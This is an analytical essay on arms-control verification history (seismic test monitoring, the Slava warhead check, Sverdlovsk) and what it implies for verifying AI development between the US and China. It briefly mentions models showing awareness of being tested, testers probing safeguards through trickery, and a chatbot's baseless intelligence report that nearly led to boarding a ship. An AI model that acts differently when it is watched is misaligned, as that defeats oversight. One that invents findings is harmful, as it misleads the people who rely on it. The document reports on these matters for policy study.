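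In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union tried out methods for verifying nuclear tests on each other's territory. The United States exploded a device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded one in Kazakhstan on 14 September, each with scientists from the other country present.

For the American explosion, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test had been well within the limit. Van der Vink and Paine accept that CORRTEX had performed as advertised, since its stated margin of error was 30 per cent. Any country that tests close to a limit will sometimes produce readings above it, but the American government had been treating such readings as signs of cheating when they came from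 Soviet tests in Kazakhstan.

The Soviet explosion let seismologists compare methods. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) describes the recordings made by NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute. At one Norwegian station, the most commonly used waves, which pass deep through the earth, gave a magnitude of 6.9 for the Soviet test and 5.1 for the American one, although the yields were similar. The waves from the Soviet test were about 60 times as large. NORSAR also measured Lg waves, which travel in the earth's crust, and found a magnitude of 5.97 for the Soviet test, consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) reports the same magnitude from four stations within 750 kilometres and converts it to a yield of 118 kilotons using a formula based on Nevada tests.

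Averaging the results of several independent methods of estimating an explosion's yield reduces random error. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of 2, their average is accurate to within a factor of 2 raised to the power 1/√Z, or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the readings share, such as a wrong correction for the rock. To remove that error, somebody has to measure an explosion of known yield at the same site.

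Officials also misused the random error. Witnesses from the Defense Department told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and that a cheating state could not count on the error to make its test look smaller, since a 200-kiloton test might just as well have looked like 250.

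The experiment helped settle the dispute about yields, but not the one about testing. In February 1990 the American report on Soviet compliance dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. That September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new verification rules. CORRTEX requires a hole next to the device before the explosion, so it can check whether a declared test was as small as promised but cannot find a secret one. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that opponents of a complete test ban saw this as a virtue, because work on CORRTEX took time away from detecting secret tests.

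### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

Cochran and Velikhov also led the second well-known private experiment (Hughes, *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*). The two governments were negotiating cuts in strategic weapons and disagreed about nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Soviets wanted to limit them, but the United States refused on principle to say which of its ships carried nuclear warheads.

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy let American and Soviet scientists examine the cruiser *Slava*, anchored in the Black Sea off Yalta. They were told that one launcher held a single nuclear-armed missile and that the ship carried no other nuclear weapons. The scientists tried seven types of detector. An American germanium detector on the launch tube recorded gamma rays with the energies characteristic of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. The team calculated that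 it could probably have identified both materials from four metres away. The Soviet team flew helicopters past the ship at about 30 and 80 metres to look for neutrons, which plutonium also gives off.

This was the first time either government had knowingly let foreigners bring such a precise gamma-ray detector close to one of its warheads. The readings confirmed that the launcher contained a warhead without revealing details of its design, so the Soviet Union gave away much less than it would have by opening the missile.

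The conditions were also favourable. The launcher stood above the deck, with no shielding, and the hosts had said where to look. Finding a hidden warhead behind thick steel would have been much harder, and the experiment gave no information about what other ships were carrying. The United States did not change its policy. In 1991 the two countries promised to tell each other every year how many nuclear cruise missiles they planned to deploy at sea, with no inspections to check the figures, and the unverified pledges to take nuclear weapons off surface ships soon followed.

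### Rehearsing a monitoring network

Private groups organised the stations in Kazakhstan and the visit to the *Slava*. The Group of Scientific Experts, by contrast, worked under the United Nations' disarmament conference in Geneva and included scientists from both superpowers. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the idea for the group to two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. After a meeting of experts in 1973, they concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, which the conference created in July 1976.

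By then, governments had argued for nearly two decades about what seismology could do. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 considered a network that would fail to identify a tenth of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more, which would then require site inspections. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. The group's task was to specify a network, and it then tested one on a large scale.

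| Test | Dates | Stations | Countries | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October to December 1984 | 75 | 37 | 3 |
| Second | April to June 1991 | 60 | 34 | 4 |
| Third | January 1995 to 2000 | 133 by the end | 60 by the end | 1 |

In the first test, analysts at each station measured the arrival times and sizes of seismic waves from their recordings and sent the numbers by telex. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, combined these measurements to locate the events. In the second, stations also sent parts of the recordings, so that analysts elsewhere could check the measurements. Four centres took turns merging their lists of events, and the participants concluded that a real system should have only one centre.

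The group started the third test while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations adopted in September 1996. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) reports that in the first year, the network detected and located events about as well as theory predicted where there were enough stations. Coverage was uneven, so many conclusions were based on selected regions. Recruiting countries took much longer than expected and often required money or technical help. The network also needed more calibration before it could locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres on every continent.

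The United States paid an estimated $30 million a year for the data centre, and in 2000 donated the centre's software to the treaty's organisation in Vienna. The treaty has never entered into force, but its monitoring network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

Ringdal and colleagues, who all worked at NORSAR and helped to build the system, credit part of this success to trust among the experts and to a favourable political climate. But the experts also needed data to locate explosions. They shared a common set of recordings, so if a country had misreported its own, the other countries' recordings could have contradicted it. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that when researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War, they found that NORSAR had recorded every test.

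### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax, an animal disease that is also a classic biological weapon. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military microbiology facility in the city, which would have been strong evidence that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The Soviet government said that the victims had eaten meat from infected cattle.

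In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to argue that contaminated animal feed had infected livestock and that residents had bought the meat privately. They showed slides from autopsies. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the American government to give up its own biological weapons, was among the experts who found the explanation plausible. Anthrax did occur in the region's livestock, and contaminated meat had caused outbreaks before.

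The visitors had chosen all the evidence, and a government covering up a leak would have been as willing to send them as an honest government. The details in their presentation made it more persuasive than a bare denial, but the Americans could not independently check those details.

In May 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city that year and the next. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. These showed damage typical of anthrax that victims had breathed in rather than eaten.

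The team used an official list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families to work out where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Tainted meat could not explain why the deaths lay along the path of the wind. In 1994 the team reported in *Science* that at least 66 people had died and attributed the deaths to an airborne release from the facility.

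Much of the new evidence was also testimony, based on what widows and neighbours remembered. But the families did not know what pattern their answers would make on a map, and nobody could coach them to match weather records that the researchers obtained separately.

### Biological sites and nuclear laboratories in the 1990s

Yeltsin's admission left open whether the Soviet weapons programme had ended. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement that allowed visits to one another's non-military biological sites, with unrestricted access, sampling and interviews. Visits to military sites were to follow. This gave inspectors far more access than the NRDC had in Kazakhstan, where its hosts could switch off the instruments.

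American and British experts toured Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russians then visited sites in the United States and Britain. The visits produced new suspicions on both sides. The Russians, for instance, questioned a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons. Talks about military sites stalled, and Russia never opened its military sites.

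Part of the difficulty was that a biological site has no equivalent of the gamma rays from the *Slava*. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, gives the example of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector can confirm that the tank exists and sample its current contents, but would still have to ask the hosts what it is for. The three governments also had no verification body to turn to, because the ban on biological weapons never created one.

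The exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories had the more modest aim of finding ways to protect and keep track of nuclear material. Scientists from Los Alamos and other American weapons laboratories began working with Chinese counterparts in 1994, and in 1998 they demonstrated such a system together at an institute in Beijing. The two sides agreed in advance on what they could discuss and concentrated on methods, not weapon designs. The exchanges were not meant to check whether either side was keeping its promises, and both sides learned little about that.

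In 1999 a committee of the US Congress chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information about several American warheads. China denied it, but the exchange stopped. Prosecutors brought 59 charges against Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, and dropped all but one in 2000, when he pleaded guilty to mishandling classified information. A similar American exchange with Russian laboratories lasted until 2005, so weapons scientists could do this kind of work. But the joint projects with China depended on political support, which disappeared during the espionage scandal, whether or not any secrets had leaked through them.

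### Why some exchanges produced evidence

Besides good instruments, the successful experiments in Kazakhstan and on the *Slava* had three things in common. Scientists measured something physical at the place where the disputed activity happened. Both sides could take readings or examine the data. They also understood what a breach would look like, since a larger explosion makes larger seismic waves and plutonium gives off gamma rays of known energies.

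The visits to biological sites had the first of these advantages but not the last, and the Soviet doctors' tour had none. This suggests that access matters less than whether visitors can measure something that would differ if the host were lying, so a brief visit with the right detector may reveal more than a week of unrestricted access.

Testimony can still be strong evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. Yeltsin's admission was only a statement, but a Russian government had little reason to invent it. Investigators can also use testimony to decide where to measure, as they did with the memories of the families in Sverdlovsk. Testimony is weakest when a government that may be cheating says it isn't, which is the situation that matters most for verification.

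I think politics explains why the experiments in Kazakhstan, in Nevada and on the Black Sea happened, but not why they were informative. They all took place between 1986 and 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted agreements with Washington and probably had little to fear from the results. A government that was cheating might have refused to take part, so the willing hosts were not a random sample. But political willingness did not make every exchange informative, since the Soviet doctors also came to the United States during those years, with official approval, and left their audience less well informed than before.

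### What carries over to AI

The seismic waves from a nuclear test are unusually helpful to a verifier because they reach stations in other countries, such as Norway, whether or not the host approves. A training run produces no comparable signal, since a data centre also draws power and gives off heat when it does other work. Detailed evidence of what the chips did stays inside the building, on machines the host controls.

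The closest precedent for checking a training run is the test aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, where scientists brought a detector to a place their hosts had chosen. Such a check can help show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. The test-ban network could listen for unannounced explosions, but no similar network can listen for unannounced training runs.

The 1988 experiment is easier to copy. Each country could run a training job of known size in one of its own data centres while the other measured it with its own tools. Comparing the readings with the true figure would show both countries how large the errors are and how often an honest run looks like a breach. Without this step, they might repeat the mistake over Kazakhstan. A method calibrated on American chips could misjudge Chinese chips by a consistent amount, and the American side might take the error for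 cheating. The calibration would also go out of date, because developers replace their chips and software every few years, whereas the rock under a test site stays the same for decades.

Secrets are harder to protect in AI monitoring than they were on the *Slava*. Gamma-ray measurements there confirmed that a warhead was present without revealing its detailed design, but Daley warns that even a series of summary reports on chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley wants each side to be able to check what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that nobody has yet shown that this would work against a hostile state.

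The Group of Scientific Experts is an attractive model because it began testing long before a treaty was in sight. Daley calls the model imperfect because the group took two decades and could rely on existing arms-control institutions. An AI version would need short rounds of testing that participants could revise as the technology changes, and it might start with unofficial exercises or separate national ones. Shih and colleagues also draw on past cooperation in discussing how the United States and China could develop verification tools that both would trust.

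Unofficial monitoring can start quickly when the instruments already exist. The first station in Kazakhstan opened 48 days after Cochran proposed the project, using seismometers mostly borrowed from an American oceanography institute. Researchers are still developing the instruments that a similar team would take to a data centre.

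## What published research and released models reveal

A government with no instruments inside a rival's data centres can still read what the rival's companies publish. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, a consultant to the wartime atomic bomb project, hoped for much more from openness between nations, which he argued was itself the way to security. He made this case privately to President Roosevelt in 1944 and to the US Secretary of State in 1948, and then publicly in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950).

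### Bohr's open world

The letter and the memoranda it quotes contain five premises:

1. A secret race to build atomic weapons would put everyone in permanent danger, which may outweigh any temporary lead.
2. Customary measures cannot prevent such a race. Every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control.
3. That control can work, because producing the explosive material takes efforts of a special kind.
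4. Secrecy distorts what nations believe about each other's actions and motives, so openness would also make other agreements easier to reach.
5. The country in the lead can begin by offering full mutual openness. Even a refusal would help, because the refusing country would be confessing a lack of confidence in its own cause.

Bohr concluded that "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security". In 1944 he had expected openness to come as part of an agreement on atomic energy, but after the talks at the United Nations failed, he wanted openness to come before an agreement.

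The argument is harder to apply to AI because a trained model is itself information. A country that knows how a bomb works still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights gives its rivals the finished product. Bohr asked states to reveal their enterprises and military preparations, which is closer to announcing training runs than to giving models away.

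His claim about control only partly holds for AI, because the chips that train a leading model also serve ordinary customers. People disagree about whether a lead is worth the danger of a race, and a government that expects its lead in AI to last may well think it is.

Bohr was probably right that secrecy breeds suspicion. American analysts who lacked good data on the rock at the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan spent years reporting "likely" Soviet violations of test limits. But in AI, a refusal to be open would reveal little, because honest companies also have to protect trade secrets and guard against criminals. If honest states refused full openness 80 per cent of the time and cheating states 95 per cent, a refusal would raise a 20 per cent suspicion of cheating only to about 23 per cent.

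Bohr conceded that closed societies would have to change more than open ones. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr knew an open world would not be quite in character for the Soviet Union. Bohr's open letter first appeared in Russian in October 1985, according to Suvorov's *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (1985).

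### What companies choose to publish

Research papers are most informative about methods. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek gives the size of its new models, the amount of training data and the training schedule. It also describes repeated instability during training and how its engineers dealt with it. A foreign government can use such a paper to judge how skilled the company's engineers are and sometimes to learn what equipment they have. The technology site Tom's Hardware reports that disclosures by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, point to export-grade Nvidia chips and a second supplier that Moonshot did not name.

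Other engineers try out published methods, so publishing a false description is risky. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces several parts of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, including a way of compressing its working memory, to earlier DeepSeek papers. Moonshot reported that K3 had cut the running time of one of DeepSeek's core operations by 55 per cent.

A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It can contain unflattering results, such as Anthropic's figures on how often Mythos 5.2 showed awareness of being tested. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on a closed model through the developer's service, but not those that require access to the model's internals.

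An AI company's published safety framework sets out what the company will do if its models become dangerous enough. A rival government can compare these promises with what the company later does, but the framework itself is not evidence that the company is keeping them.

### What the law makes them disclose

California passed the first American law on frontier models, the most capable AI models. The law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework every year and all frontier developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

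SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, a large developer must normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Developers file these summaries confidentially, and CalMatters reports that the law exempts them from public records requests. A foreign government therefore cannot read the documents that would reveal the most about unreleased models.

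The European Union has a rule much like the promise to announce every large training run. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to PPC Land, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and must include its compute estimate and how it made that estimate.

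These duties apply to models on the European market. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model enters the market when a company first makes it available there commercially, whether for payment or free of charge. A Chinese or American laboratory that kept a model at home for its own research would not have to report it to the EU.

China's main requirements also apply to services offered to the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators can ask where the training data came from and how much there was. The rules exempt developers that do not offer the service to the public in China. Chinese authorities publish lists of registered services. A foreign government can learn from these lists that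 a service exists, but not how much compute went into it.

How far a foreign government can rely on these disclosures depends on whether a company would be cheating with its own government's approval. A company that lies in a required report normally risks a government penalty, which makes the report more credible than a press release. If the government has approved hiding a training run, the company no longer faces that risk. In the United States, employees, courts and journalists might still expose the lie. Fewer independent bodies could do so in China, so the same report would deserve less trust there.

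### Testing a model on one's own machines

An open-weight model gives outsiders much better evidence than a report does. They can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and test it for as long as they like. The developer cannot recognise testers and serve them a different version, as it could with a closed model. Testers can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected the test.

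In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on American cloud servers, using the settings that DeepSeek recommended (CAISI, 2026). To rule out set-up mistakes, the testers first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They had also committed to a list of tests in advance, so they could not pick the ones on which the model did badly.

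| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the first two tests but fell well behind on the others, whose questions the developer was unlikely to have seen. CAISI then combined results from 16 tests and 35 models, scoring the models like students who sit exams of varying difficulty. Every 200 points on its scale triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high (3 to the power 460/200). If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 per cent chance.

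DeepSeek's own results made the model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's paper estimated a lag of three to six months in reasoning, longer than its chosen benchmarks suggested. These differences could arise without dishonesty, since developers naturally report the tests that suit their models. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across open models, which trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones.

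Testers then probe the safeguards by asking for dangerous help and trying to trick the model into giving it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help develop cyber-attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. But it seemed to resist hijacking and trickery better than other Chinese models. These results apply to the model as released, and anyone with the weights can retrain it to refuse less.

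### Estimating the size of the training run

The weights also give outsiders a way to estimate how much compute the training took. The usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, every active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight.

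Only active weights count, because many recent models use a small part of themselves for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, divided largely among "expert" sub-networks. For each token, the model selects 6 of the 384 experts in a layer and adds one that it always uses. In all, 49 billion weights are active. DeepSeek reports that it trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

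6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Someone who used the total number of weights by mistake would get a figure about 33 times too high.

If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would take about 6.7 million chip-hours, or four weeks in a data centre with 10,000 chips. A government that knew roughly which chips a company had could check whether such a run was plausible.

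The estimate is only 3 per cent below the European threshold of 10²⁵, and it leaves out the later stages of training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding and then combined them into one. If that work and any other omitted computing added a little over 3 per cent, the total would exceed the threshold. For a model this close to the threshold, the formula is not enough to determine whether its developer had to report it.

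A more serious weakness is that outsiders can check only one of the two numbers. They can count the weights in the file and read the design from its configuration. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) did this with Kimi K3 and found 93 layers, 24 of which use the more compute-intensive method of looking back over the text. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights how many tokens the model was trained on. If DeepSeek had used 40 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, the file would be the same size, but the true compute would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold.

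The missing number matters even more for a larger model. Moonshot AI's official model description, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active weights. At that size, a training run passes 10²⁵ operations after 16 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek used.

Some developers publish enough for a stricter check. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six models and extends its "fully open" approach from the first training stage to deployment. With the data and the training software, an outsider could count the tokens and rerun a small part of the training to see whether the results match. A government could also ask the developer for a second estimate of the training compute, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) includes both approaches. If the two estimates differed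 widely, the developer would need to explain why, but checking the hardware figures requires access to the data centre or its records.

### Models that nobody publishes

All of these methods start with a model that somebody chose to release. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and outsiders know of some of them only because of what the companies announced. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found in cryptography, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Days later OpenAI released an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Neither company released the model's weights with its announcement, and a company that wanted to keep such a model secret could have published nothing.

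Developers decide when outsiders can examine even the models they release. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on time, but that was twelve days after the launch and even longer after training had finished. Open weights therefore arrive too late to reveal a training run while it is in progress.

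Several groups measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI includes separate estimates for overall ability and for hacking in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings. The UK AI Security Institute reports its test results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

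| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | About 3 months |

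The figures differ partly because the groups used different tests and models. All of them measure the gap between released models, so Raschka's 93 days could overstate or understate how far China is behind the United States. American laboratories have better models that they have not released, which would make the true gap larger, but Chinese laboratories may have some too, which would make it smaller.

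Publishing a model is weak evidence that its developer has nothing better. A company with a stronger, secret model has about as much to gain from releasing a weaker one as a company without a secret model, so the release is about equally likely in either case, however many weights the company publishes.

### The price of giving models away

Companies have commercial reasons to publish their weights, so a release is weak evidence of goodwill. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers, since other organisations would run it on theirs.

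Some of the beneficiaries are American competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that the start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work, and that the American AI developer Thinking Machines used a Kimi model to generate training data for its own model. Any government that hoped to keep a technical lead would find this hard to accept.

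Criminals can also download openly released model weights. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no laboratory can enforce a safeguard once people have downloaded the weights. The developer also cannot recall the weights if someone later discovers a dangerous ability.

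These drawbacks are a reason to separate disclosing how AI is developed from releasing the models. A government could require its companies to publish the size, date and purpose of every large training run while keeping the weights secret. This would expose far less than releasing the weights, and it would cover models that companies never release. But other governments would find these disclosures harder to check, because they would not have the weights to test.

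### Signs of closing in late 2026

In July 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government promoted Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

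Chinese companies could still publish weights under these rules, but they would need the state's permission before releasing a restricted model. Foreign analysts would then see a selection that both the company and officials had approved. The change has partly begun. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

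On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese AI models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. As The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. Industry had argued the other way in July, when 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in favour of open models.

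The chairs' proposals would still let CAISI download and test Chinese models, but they could leave it with fewer to test. Moonshot publishes weights partly to win users abroad, and if American companies can no longer use its models, it has less reason to release the next one.

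## Official talks, warning channels and matching pledges

Published papers and models show only what companies are willing to release. Governments can also question each other directly, and since 2024 the United States and China have begun to do so. They have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the United States, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these steps lets either government check what the other tells it.

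### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. The Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation wanted Washington to lift its export controls (Singer 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*).

At a meeting in Peru that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their summaries. The United States had adopted this policy for its own forces in 2022, so China's agreement was the new part. The statement did not define human control.

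President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two leaders agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. On the eve of the summit, Singer argued that the prospects were better than in 2024 because China had started investing more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the lab's results were similar to his company's. Singer wanted the talks to begin with how to test models, and opposed any deal that traded chips for safety promises.

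The talks became more specific on September 20, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls off the agenda. China's summary of the meeting did not address the proposal. But four days later, its commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

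Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages on AI together. They are nearly identical, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI), the term Trump prefers. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

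Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither subject.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the understanding from the interview. In the first, humans are involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the second, AI may not act autonomously in "major military actions". The third is only that no major operation should be launched without a human involved. A drone that chose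 its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the others.

The Chinese account of the meeting, in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi in general terms on guarding against AI's security risks and ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", but contains no military pledge.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
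|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Agenda | Testing before release, human judgement, alerts | Risks and benefits |
| Human control, November | Humans involved in major military decisions | AI under human control, with no mention of the military |

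It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a separate date for it. A week later, after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may have counted the leaders' meeting as the exchange.

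### How an incident channel works

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, summarises CNN's account. American intelligence analysts had used a chatbot to study the ship, and it reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. CNN published the story two days before Bessent made his proposal, but neither government has publicly connected the two.

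If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have seen American troops seize a Chinese ship, with no way of knowing that a software error was to blame. An incident channel is meant to pass on that explanation quickly. The process starts with a trigger, an event that meets an agreed threshold. The company or military unit involved must report the event to the sender, an office with the authority to issue a warning. The warning covers what happened, which systems are affected and whether the problem is continuing. The recipient, an office on the other side, must be staffed when the warning arrives, able to understand it and able to reach whoever commands the forces nearby. It then replies, at least to confirm receipt and preferably to ask questions or say what it will do.

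EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public information on who would staff the warning channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

| Step | What the ship incident would have required | What the governments had made public by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rule on whether to report a cancelled boarding | "Serious" incidents, with no threshold |
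| Sender | A link from the military command to the office that sends alerts | Bessent led the American talks, but nobody has named the office |
| Content | The mistake, possibly without the intelligence behind it | Nothing specific |
| Recipient | A Chinese office able to reach naval commanders | No named office |
| Reply | Confirmation, and perhaps an order to hold back | No agreed procedure |

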